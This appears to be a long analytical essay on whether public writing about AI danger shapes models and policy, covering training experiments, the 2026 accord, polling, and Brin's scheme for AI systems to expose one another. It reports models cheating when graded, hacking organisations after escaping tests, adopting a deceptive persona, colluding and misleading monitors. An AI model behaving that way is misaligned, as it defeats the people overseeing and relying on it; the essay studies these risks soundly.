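Training sometimes changes a model's behaviour only in the situations it covers. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude directly on test-like scenarios, its results in separate audits did not improve. Training on their stories and advice did affect its behaviour in other situations, but researchers can't yet reliably predict which training will have these broader effects.

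This uncertainty weakens the case for using uplifting fiction to make AI safe. It also weakens the accusation against people who warn about AI, because the influence of stories about dangerous AI may be narrow too. For example, Tice's documents about misbehaving AI had no effect outside the situations they described.

In *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes two experiments with opposite results. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give immoral answers on unrelated subjects, such as choosing Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In August 2026 Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. This model cheated and hacked when its work appeared to be graded, including in a replica of the conditions in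 which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Otherwise it behaved like the normal model and refused to help with a terrorist plot.

In Qi's experiment, the hacking came from the training tasks and did not require extra stories about evil machines. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. So even giving models only good stories would leave a major source of dangerous behaviour in place.

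The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had made a similar argument when critics said that publishing such scenarios could cause the disaster they describe. It argued that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values, and that training on hard tasks would matter more and more. After Qi's experiment, the claim about training on hard tasks seems right. But the claim about pretraining now looks too strong, because Tice's models still differed by 25 percentage points after identical later training.

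### Silence, filtering or better examples

Writing less about AI danger would do very little to improve AI models, because decades of films, novels and research papers on the subject already exist. The AI Futures Project fairly calls any new text of its own "a drop in the ocean". The harm to people would be much larger, because they would lose information about a risk that companies are taking on their behalf.

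To protect models, many people who are not alarmists would also have to stay silent. The clearest case of specific documents changing a model involves safety research. According to Transformer, Anthropic found while training Claude 4 that the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from published transcripts of Anthropic's own earlier experiments. Anthropic needed extra measures to remove the behaviour. Pinker's preferred approach, careful engineering that studies failures, would produce more documents of this kind. The risk that writing about dangerous AI will influence models is therefore no reason to prefer constructive engagement to alarm.

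Filtering leaves the work to developers, who choose the training data. A developer can leave a novel out of a training set or label it as an example of bad behaviour, while the novelist can't control which companies copy her book. But broad filtering could leave a model knowing almost nothing about AI risk, which would make it a poor assistant to a safety researcher or a legislator. In Tice's experiments, adding examples of good AI behaviour to ordinary text also worked much better than filtering, and adding them to filtered text worked about as well as adding them to ordinary text.

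The case is stronger for filtering specific technical material, such as accounts of how researchers monitor models. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, argues that a model which has to work out for itself how to evade security measures is more likely to make a mistake that exposes it.

Adding good examples has the most evidence behind it. Brin doubted that ethical teaching could outweigh so many counterexamples. Tice's best-behaved model was trained on ordinary web text that included all the counterexamples, yet adding about 1% more material changed its choices dramatically. Many of the added documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. Writing such documents requires thinking about what an AI might do wrong, and a taboo on the subject would make that harder.

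All of this depends on developers making the effort. A careless company could train on everything it finds and add nothing, and public warnings might then make its models slightly worse. But requiring a few dozen companies to test for this would be far easier than stopping everyone else from writing about AI. The AI Futures Project compares the second approach to locking ourselves in a self-driving car that takes its destination from the sum of all human writing, then begging people never to mention Death Valley.

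Researchers who publish transcripts of a named model misbehaving have more reason to be careful than novelists or campaigners, because a later model may have the same name. They can still publish the transcripts with a label that lets developers find them and exclude them from training data.

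## From public warnings to policy in 2023 and 2026

People who warn about AI mostly hope to change what governments do. Governments acted soon after bursts of warnings in 2023 and in the autumn of 2026, but the timing alone doesn't show that the warnings were the reason. If the warnings worked through the public, the press must have reported them, readers must have become more worried, and they must have ranked AI high enough among their concerns for politicians to care. Warnings can also reach officials directly, in which case public opinion may not need to change.

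### What survived from 2023

The pause letter came out on 22 March 2023, and no leading laboratory paused. Within weeks, YouGov found that 58 to 61% of Americans supported a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 Americans that April and told them that some technology leaders had signed the letter while others disagreed. With that more neutral wording, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed one.

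In the same poll, 72% said they worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's harmful effects. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. A politician who read the whole poll would have concluded that voters liked the idea of a pause but wouldn't punish anyone for ignoring it.

Governments acted anyway. A week after the letter, the British government published a white paper that proposed no new AI law. The extinction statement followed on 30 May, and on 7 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety. At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Washington, seven companies promised in July to let outsiders test their models, and on 30 October President Biden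 signed an executive order on AI. It required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report safety test results to the government.

ChatGPT's sudden popularity would probably have produced some of this without any warnings. Biden's White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the parts of the order about bias and privacy had earlier roots. The warnings are more likely to have led to the reporting duty, because the Blueprint contained nothing like it. Even that is uncertain, since Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had found plenty more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI.

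The reporting duty was the only one of these measures that bound companies, and it ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institutes that Britain and the United States set up to test AI models have survived, but both have dropped the word "safety" from their names.

California produced a more durable result. The Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement, and its political arm co-sponsored a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk. The governor vetoed the bill, then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report influenced the narrower law he signed in September 2025, which Anthropic endorsed and which binds the largest developers. The law's history suggests that a warning can take more than two years to affect the law, and that somebody has to turn it into a bill in the meantime.

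### From a resignation to an accord

The events of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had compromised three organisations after a configuration error gave the models internet access, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). The same month, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which said that industry and government might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, according to the Greek news site Insider.gr.

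On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining there and at OpenAI for three years. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), though such figures usually count views, which can include several by the same person. He wanted the laboratories to coordinate and suggested this might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

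Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence aligned, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the same reply, he gave his estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. This was unusual because he was staying at the company, which made him harder to dismiss as disgruntled than a departing employee.

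Senator Bernie Sanders responded within a day, saying on 9 September that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown followed on 12 September. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used her annual speech that month to invite the main laboratories to discuss how the European Union could help them pace their work. She argued that if the people developing the technology were clear about it, governments should be too, according to Dima (2026) in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*.

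Trump rejected Sanders's idea and kept arguing that America had to lead. But on 29 September, exactly three weeks after Coxon's posts, he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (On the same day he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

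1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that doesn't comply.

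In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and will use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek rules on human oversight, disclosure and independent checks. So far this is one government's proposal.

| Step | Date | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
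| Pause letter | 22 March 2023 | No. No leading laboratory paused. |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | No. It asked for no specific action. |
| Biden's executive order | 30 October 2023 | It did, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | No. |
| California's law on advanced AI | September 2025 | Yes, mainly developers with revenue above $500 million. |
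| Sanders's proposal | September 2026 | No. Congress has not passed it. |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Not legally. |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed 30 November 2026 | No. |

### How much credit the warnings deserve

The accord gave the people warning about AI very little of what they had asked for. Coxon wanted a temporary ban on improving models, Sanders wanted a pause, and Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. The accord provides for audits that the companies arrange themselves. It looks much like the voluntary promises of July 2023, but fewer of the same companies signed it. Amazon and Microsoft had made the 2023 promises. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came to the White House in 2026 but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

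Still, a president who called warnings about AI a "hoax" summoned the industry and signed a safety document, and the uproar of the previous three weeks probably had something to do with it. It is hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the accidents. The accord's passage about hacking clearly reflects the July incidents, which by then included one at Meta and a fourth at Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

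Safety researchers had resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings in earlier years, and no president responded with an accord, which suggests that a resignation was not enough. The July escapes may not have been enough either. In the six weeks or more between them and Coxon's posts, the companies paused some tests and Nvidia organised an industry alliance on AI security, but the White House did not produce an accord, although governments are slow and something might have been on its way. Most likely, the accidents made Coxon's warning believable, and the warning then turned them into a political problem. That fits how Engagious's August focus groups reacted to the Hugging Face incident.

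### What people told pollsters

Politico commissioned the broadest survey of the episode. The research firm Public First interviewed more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries between 13 and 15 September, the first three days after Amodei's essay. In one question, respondents chose between pausing further development to reduce the risks, because AI is already advanced enough, and having companies continue to build more powerful models for the sake of large benefits. According to irtafax, support for a pause ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in Britain, and support for continuing ranged from 30.6% to 39.8% across the six countries.

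Across the six countries, an average of 12% of people thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and 25.8% saw a moderate risk. In every country, more than half rated the risk as moderate or higher. Americans were more fatalistic than average. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought destruction almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Only 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were issuing such warnings as a marketing stunt, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

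These are all rich Western countries, and their mood doesn't represent the world's. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports a Gallup survey published that same month, in which positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. People can feel positive about AI and still want a pause, but campaigners who assume that the whole world shares Britain's worries will be disappointed.

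An American poll released by Quinnipiac University on 30 September found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Asked what American AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS found a similar preference for slowing down over stopping.

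The share of Americans who seem to fear extinction varies enormously with the wording of the question. In October, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll listed various risks and let people call each one high or not. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Another reputable poll, taken within about a fortnight of that one, found fear of extinction in 73% of the country. Both figures are fair, but "concerned that it could potentially" is much easier to agree with than "high risk". Nobody can therefore measure the effect of a warning by comparing one pollster's figure from before it with another pollster's figure from after it.

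### Whether opinion moved in September

A better method is to find questions that one pollster asked both before and after the warnings.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? (Reuters/Ipsos) | About the same share in August 2025 | 62% in early October 2026 |
| Is AI having a negative impact on society? (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% by 20 September 2026 |
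| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |

The first row is the most informative because it is about catastrophe. Voters were no more likely to see AI as a danger to humankind in October 2026 than fourteen months earlier. During those months, AI agents had broken out of tests, a researcher had resigned in front of 100 million people, and three of the most powerful men in the industry had called for a slowdown.

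The three-point rise in the second row may be noise. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* gives the September sample as 1,277 adults. If the August sample was about as large, the margin of error on the difference between them is nearly four points either way. The result is then compatible with anything from no change to a rise of almost seven points, but not with a transformation of public opinion. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news of the companies' calls for a slowdown.

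Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of Quinnipiac respondents expecting more harm than good from AI had already risen 11 points in the year to March 2026, well before the escapes and the resignation. The share then stayed the same through both events. But the question is about daily life, and someone newly worried about extinction might still expect AI to help with her emails.

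Polls don't show a surge in support for a pause either. Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour in April 2023. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven. Politico found 48% of Americans in favour in the middle of the September uproar. The wordings differ too much to show that support fell, but if the warnings had won over millions of people, one would expect Politico's figure to be higher.

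YouGov's headlines suggest otherwise. In Britain, it published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the warnings. In the United States, it published its 18 to 21 September poll with The Economist as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). I'd give these headlines some weight, and general worry about AI may well have risen in September even though belief in catastrophe did not. But worry was already growing in both countries, so a poll taken after the warnings would show a rise whether they caused it or the trend simply continued.

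To do better, pollsters would have needed to survey the same people in early September and again two weeks later, and compare those who had heard of Coxon with those who hadn't. Even that comparison would be imperfect, since people who follow AI news were probably more worried to begin with.

### Liberals and conservatives

In YouGov's longest comparison, the share of liberals in the United States who were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

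The warnings of September 2026 may not explain this increase, because three years separate the two measurements. In that time hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots, companies began to blame AI for layoffs, data centres went up near people's homes, and the heads of several AI companies became visibly friendly with Trump. Any of these could have made liberals more suspicious of AI. Concern may not even have risen steadily between the two dates. Rethink Priorities quotes an April 2023 YouGov poll in which 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, and in 2024, as New Humanist reported, the figure was 39%. If YouGov asked the question the same way both times, concern fell after the first wave of warnings and rose later for some other reason.

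Conservative concern fell by only one point. It should have fallen further if the warnings had provoked a backlash on the right, and risen if the warnings or the accidents had persuaded everyone. Perhaps conservatives heard the same alarming news as liberals but also heard their president say that slowing down would give China the lead, and the two effects cancelled out. The polls don't show whether this happened or conservatives paid no attention.

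A gap between Democrats and Republicans has opened since 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found that in July of that year, three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. By October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

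On other questions the parties are still close. Among both Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters, 17% told Politico that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Harris's voters were more likely to support a pause, by 58% to 44%. Yet majorities of both parties, 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats, told Reuters and Ipsos that they wanted stricter government regulation. Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump ally on the hard right, wants federal action as much as Sanders does.

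An experiment from before this split suggests that the arguments did not cause it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy a statement by an invented politician about the economic effects of AI and automation. Some read an optimistic statement, some a pessimistic one and some a balanced one, and a control group read nothing. The pessimistic statement most affected people who had started out hopeful about the technology, and the optimistic one most affected those who had started out gloomy, so the statements brought the two groups closer together. Outside the experiment, people hear such statements from politicians they already have opinions about, such as Sanders or Trump. The statements were also about jobs and wages, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about arguments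 over extinction.

The practical danger for campaigners is that AI risk, like climate change, becomes a cause that one party adopts and the other opposes on principle. That hadn't happened by October 2026. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI.

### Belief without priority

Most Americans already wanted more AI regulation before the warnings of 2026. In a survey that ended on 20 March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Congress had still not passed a law by the end of September, and by early October members expected to be away from Washington until after the midterm elections. Campaigners who believe public opinion is the obstacle have to explain why a majority this large achieved so little.

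The obvious explanation is salience. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both thought it likely and named AI as a top issue.

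Roughly one in fourteen voters who expected AI to end humanity considered it a top issue (2 ÷ 27), compared with about one in eighteen other voters (4 ÷ 73). These numbers are small enough that rounding could change either fraction a good deal, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters considered AI a top issue.

That is strange if the respondents meant what they said. Some probably didn't, and ticked "likely" out of general pessimism. Others may have meant it but seen nothing for a politician to do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that he feared for his job and brought up *The Terminator*, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know." Witte's model of fear predicts this reaction from a frightened person who doesn't believe in any remedy. If this sense of helplessness is the main reason for AI's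 low salience, more frightening warnings won't raise it, but a bill that people think could work might.

The biggest gap in the evidence is whether September changed this. Reuters described AI as a significant issue in the campaign for the November midterms, and 57% of registered voters said that the Trump administration wasn't taking the risks seriously enough or at all. But voters were also angry about data centres and electricity prices, and 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60% for illegal immigration. Those concerns alone could have moved AI up the list of priorities. Asking Jain's question again in October, with a follow-up about why, would have done much to settle this.

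Politicians also have reason to doubt that worried voters will act. In a late 2024 experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement about AI raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. Almost 43% of all participants then said they intended to sign a petition on AI, but only about 3% signed. Optimistic or balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about three points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians were sensible to keep quiet about AI, since raising the subject changed opinions without mobilizing voters.

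### What moves lawmakers

If public opinion barely moved in September and officials acted anyway, the warnings may have influenced them directly rather than through public opinion. There is a little direct evidence on how lawmakers respond.

Before ChatGPT appeared, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy. They randomly sent each legislator a story, expert information or a neutral message, then recorded who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar. Stories attracted about as much interest as expert information, and both attracted more than the neutral message. That is mildly encouraging for people like Soares, who relies more on plain speech than on technical detail. But the emails weren't about extinction, and clicking on a link doesn't show how a legislator would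 vote.

Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023. Democrats were more in favour of regulating AI in both years, but support grew most among Republicans, a majority of whom backed government oversight by 2023. Many officials in both parties said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. As with YouGov's survey, the shift could be due to any of several events, since ChatGPT's release, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came between the two waves. Still, the survey shows that Republican politicians were open to regulation under a Democratic president who favoured it, which makes the later division look less inevitable.

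ControlAI, a British campaign group, took its warning directly to lawmakers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), its adviser Leticia García describes how she and her colleagues wrote to members of the British parliaments and assemblies to ask for meetings, and told those who agreed that AI could cause human extinction. She found that most of them knew little about AI beyond having used a chatbot, and that few had heard the argument before. Many agreed to support the group's campaign, and by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

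García is reporting on her own work, and parliamentarians who accept a meeting about extinction are presumably more open to the idea than those who don't answer. Signing a campaign also commits a politician to little. A year later Britain still had no such law, and Burnham indicated that he wanted international principles first. Still, her account and Soares's dinner story both suggest that blunt talk shocks officials less than the people briefing them expect. Her account also suggests a simpler explanation than fear for whatever effect the warnings had. If legislators had never heard the argument, informing them could change their behaviour without frightening them.

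Executive action is quick but easy to undo. A president can sign an accord three weeks after a scandal because it requires no vote in Congress, and he or his successor can abandon it for the same reason. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Laws like California's take longer to pass and are harder to repeal, and they usually need legislators who expect their voters to care.

### The claim that extinction doesn't engage the public

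In late 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues concluded from their ranking of messages that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Less than a year later, a thread on that theme became one of the most widely seen pieces of writing about AI. Seven in ten Americans followed the news about a slowdown, a senator promised a bill within a day, and AI shares fell. These events contradict the paper's conclusion if it is read as a claim about attention.

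They also made a claim about action, which the evidence supports better. There was little sign of the public acting in September 2026. The Britons who told Opinium that they had cut down on AI had changed only their personal habits. The visible action came from a few people in unusual positions: an insider who resigned, a colleague who backed him, executives who asked to be slowed down and politicians who responded. The issues that voters ranked as more serious were largely those Trippenbach and colleagues had recommended. In the October ABC poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

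The message ranking also came before the Hugging Face break-in, and Coxon was not a campaigner choosing a theme. He had given up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world, a large sacrifice to make for a claim he didn't believe. A leaflet about extinction can't offer that evidence of sincerity. Trippenbach and colleagues' advice may therefore still be right for someone writing a leaflet, even though they were wrong to rule the theme out.

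## Brin's proposal that AI systems hold one another to account

Brin objects that people who warn about AI offer no workable method, and he believes he has one. He wants the most powerful AI systems to compete, and people to reward them for exposing one another's wrongdoing. *Wired* published a short version of the idea in 2023 as "Give Every AI a Soul—or Else", and Brin expanded it in *AiLIEN MINDS*. In *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'* (2026), he says the core of the book is how to get very intelligent machines to restrain each other even after companies and governments have lost control of them.

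### The argument from history

For thousands of years, priests and philosophers told powerful people to behave better. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin argues that this made decent people slightly more decent and had no effect on the worst. He says things improved over the last couple of centuries because some societies spread power widely enough for victims and rivals to confront abusers, and he gives courts, markets, science, democracy and sport as examples. A lawyer looks for holes in the other side's case, a scientist can build a reputation by finding a colleague's error, and an opposition party publicises the government's failures. In a January 2026 survey for Imagining the Digital Future, Brin (2026) called such competition "the only method that ever tamed human predators".

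Brin expects ethical rules for AI to fail, as sermons did. He wrote in 2024 that a sufficiently clever machine that has to obey rules will become a lawyer and find ways around them, and that the best defence against a lawyer is another lawyer. In a May 2026 update to the book, he also argues that locking AI systems up favours the ones that escape, and that these will be the ancestors of all the rest.

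Brin complains that experts imagine only three futures. In one, a few companies and governments keep control of their AI systems, like feudal lords in castles. In another, AI copies itself into every corner of the internet, like the monster in the 1958 film *The Blob*. In the third, a single system rules everything, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. He proposes instead a society of separate AI systems, each with an identity and something to lose.

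### How it would work

In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) lists three incentives. The first should encourage the most capable AI systems to become distinct individuals, because a system can't compete with rivals if it has merged with them. The second should reward a system that exposes a rival's faults, perhaps with memory, processing power or other resources. The third should let systems that grow and behave well reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, so that none becomes too big to challenge.

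Brin described the identity scheme on the Mindplex Podcast. AI systems above a certain level of ability would register an identity. The identity would be kept in a particular computer at a known location, while the rest of the system could run anywhere. A bank or customer could look up the identity and see the system's reputation before dealing with it. Enough people would refuse to do business with unregistered systems to penalize them for not registering.

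Suppose two AI agents, Alder and Birch, buy supplies for restaurants. Alder promises its customers the lowest price but secretly favours a wholesaler that pays it commissions. A café owner asks Birch to check last quarter's invoices. Birch finds 40 orders for goods that another wholesaler was offering for less, and traces the commissions to Alder's account. It reports this under its own registered identity. A human panel examines the invoices and payments and lets Alder reply. If the accusation holds up, the panel records it against Alder's identity, and customers who look Alder up go elsewhere. Birch earns some computing time, and probably some of Alder's customers. If Birch made the story up, its own record suffers.

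Birch has a commercial motive for accusing Alder, so the panel should discount the accusation, much as a listener should discount an AI executive's warning. But Birch has also produced invoices that anyone can check.

Whether the threat of exposure deters Alder depends on how much it can lose. Say, with invented figures, that the commissions bring in $2 million, which Alder keeps whatever happens, and that exposure would cost it $5 million in future honest business. Fraud stops paying once the chance of exposure, p, is above 40%:

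p × $5 million > $2 million, so p > 0.4

### Copies and reputations

If Alder can register a copy of itself under a new name and win back most of its customers, exposure might cost it only $1 million. Fraud would then be profitable even if Birch caught it every time. To deter this, the registry could charge heavily for new identities, or customers could distrust newcomers, as lenders distrust people with no credit history. Either measure would also hurt honest newcomers, whom Brin's proposal relies on for competition.

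Copying also makes it hard to say who the reputation belongs to. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that creates 17 copies of itself to improve the internet connection. The copies consult another company's model and work with cheaper agents that vanish when the job is done. One of these systems uses a defence contractor's network without permission. It isn't clear which one did it, or whether the assistant and its copies count as one culprit or eighteen. An agent that expects to vanish soon also has no reputation to protect.

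Brin's descriptions of the scheme differ on what would be registered. On the podcast, he wanted to register only the more capable systems, which would leave out the cheap agents. In a March interview with Techstrong TV (2026), he wanted an identifier for each running copy, which could mean registering billions of copies, many of them lasting only a few minutes.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which identifies a lasting AI agent with consistent goals. Thin identity is enough to sue an AI's owner, but Brin's proposal needs thick identity because he wants the threat of consequences to deter the AI systems themselves.

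Arbel and colleagues propose to get both from a new kind of company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate. If one of the AI systems running it broke the law, the company could lose the money and computing power they all needed. The systems would therefore share control only with others whose goals they trusted, and companies that chose badly would tend to go bankrupt.

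This deals with copying better than Brin's registered computer does, because the reputation belongs to the company, whoever runs it, and nobody has to decide which copies count as the same AI. But nobody has tried it, and a company with few assets could still commit a fraud, pay out the proceeds and collapse.

### Collusion and shared blind spots

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who co-hosted the podcast, objected that 10,000 AI systems could merge into one mind, which 10,000 people cannot do. For the proposal to work, most of the systems would have to want to stay separate. Brin replied that a ruler without critics comes to believe their own delusions, and that AI systems ought to recognise this. He also argued that refusing to trade with unidentified systems would put schemers at a disadvantage, even if some were secretly cooperating. But this would not hurt colluders with valid identities.

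Brin's rewards for informers are a more promising defence. Competition authorities break up human cartels by letting the first member to confess escape punishment, so each member must worry that another will confess first. The same offer might split a group of AI systems with different goals, but it would fail with copies that all have the same goal. People might also find it hard to detect an agreement between AI systems. Brin's update to the book mentions language models that passed behavioural traits to new models through hidden signals in training data.

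AI systems can also fail together without conspiring. Suppose that each of three watchdogs misses one fraud in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of frauds. If they all miss the same frauds, 20% go undetected, the same as with one watchdog.

Existing models seem to fall in between. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this overlap is to be expected, because people and models alike are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. A bigger worry for Brin's proposal is that the more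 accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They underrated stronger models. A watchdog with these biases would miss some frauds and accuse some honest systems more capable than itself. Checking an invoice may well be easier than answering an exam question, so the results could overstate the problem for a case like Alder's. But they suggest that a customer who buys watchdogs from three companies won't get three independent judgments.

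Another reason Brin wants a wide variety of AI systems is that he worries one could invent a plot by a rival and "save" people from it to win their gratitude. He admits he can't promise the trick would fail. He takes comfort that an AI pretending to look after people by actually doing so would have no reason to stop. But it would have a reason once it no longer needed their approval.

### Whether the history supports him

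Human judges may not be able to follow arguments between machines far more intelligent than they are. Brin answers that competing AI systems would advise people and warn them about each other's tricks. That can work when checking an accusation is easier than discovering the wrongdoing, as with Alder's invoices. It would help much less if two systems disagreed about whether a chip design contained a back door that no human engineer could recognise.

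Brin says that the AI systems must be "relatively equal" and concedes that this would be difficult to arrange. But the history he cites also depends on some equality between the powerful and the people they might harm. Medieval lords had rivals as strong as themselves, yet Brin told the podcast that their checks on each other were insufficient. He says life improved when ordinary people gained enough power to challenge their rulers. In a world of superintelligent machines, people would lack that power, as medieval peasants did.

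The Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ran as his private possession from 1885, is a closer parallel. In 1904 Britain, a rival colonial power, published a report by its consul Roger Casement on forced labour, mutilation and killing there. The outcry helped make Leopold hand the territory to the Belgian state in 1908. A rival had exposed the abuse of people too weak to stop it, much as Brin hopes one AI will expose another. But the report came almost two decades after Leopold's rule began, and the Congolese remained under foreign rule after it ended.

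Brin would answer that people have leverage the Congolese lacked, because AI systems need electricity, chips and factories. He thinks people should keep control of these for another 20 to 30 years while they work out the rules. Goertzel replied that there is "no unified us", since different groups of people are trying to kill each other. A government that cut off a dishonest but useful AI might fall behind one that didn't. The scheme would also use up people's leverage, because each reward of processors and memory would make an AI a little less dependent on people. Companies run by AI systems could accumulate such resources even faster.

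Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, an older post about Brin's idea, quotes the writer Michael Anissimov's objection that AI systems may not care about an invitation to join human society. Social feelings evolved in humans over millions of years, and an AI wouldn't have them unless someone built them in. The post replies that belonging to a civilisation has such great advantages that joining would be the only rational choice for AI systems, but this is true only as long as they can't get those advantages by force.

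Goertzel thinks mutual accountability is very important for AI systems around the human level, but he is less sure that it makes sense for superintelligence. He seems right. People have leverage over Alder because it needs to trade with them and they can refuse. The systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear could do without human customers, so the scheme offers much less protection against them. Brin asks whether anyone can think of another way for people to have leverage. The lack of an obvious alternative is a fair reason to try his method, but it isn't evidence that the method would work.

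### What it asks of governments, and what exists

Brin prefers broad incentives to detailed technical rules because he thinks regulators can't keep up with the technology. Even so, his scheme needs a good deal of government, because someone has to run the registry, judge accusations, pay informers and stop any one system from becoming too powerful. Brin agreed with a reader of his blog who warned that, without laws and referees, rivalry between AI systems could become an arms race.

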